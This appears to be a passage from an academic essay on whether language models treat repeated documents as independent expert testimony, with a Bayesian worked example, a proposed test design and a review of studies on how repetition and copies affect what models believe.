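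This objection is partly right, because expert testimony carries information and a positive pass-through does not prove that a model is unreasonable. But the amount of information in a set of documents depends on where they came from. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should then move to 27%. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, and raise the probability to 94%. If ten newspapers reprint one expert's endorsement, the probability should stay at 27%, even though there are still ten supporting documents.

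Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a novice should not simply count the experts on each side. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle about opinions that are not independent. A newspaper that carefully chooses which experts to quote, for example, may add some information. Automatic copies of a web page add practically none, so they make the clearest test.

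A tester can compare two equal rises in the supporting share, one from automatic copies and the other from statements by experts who studied the question separately. The model should respond much more to the experts' statements if it treats text as testimony, and about equally to both if it follows the text mix. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for evidence in prompts, comparing copied records with separate pieces of evidence while holding the number of records and the amount of text constant. The specialists should also rate the evidence twice, once from the studies alone and once with informed expert opinion included. If *β* falls to near zero with the second rating, testimony is enough to explain the effect.

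The results so far suggest that models count copies to some extent. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition in a prompt could reverse a model's preference for more credible sources, and that instructions did not fully correct this. In Slocum and colleagues' training experiments, repeated documents worked about as well as new ones for plausible claims, and credible-looking sources made no difference. Neither result fits a model that weighs testimony carefully. But both studies used artificial material, and in the training experiments no source contradicted another. In a real dispute, a tester should describe a high pass-through as the model following the text, and call it a mistake only if the added documents carried little independent information.
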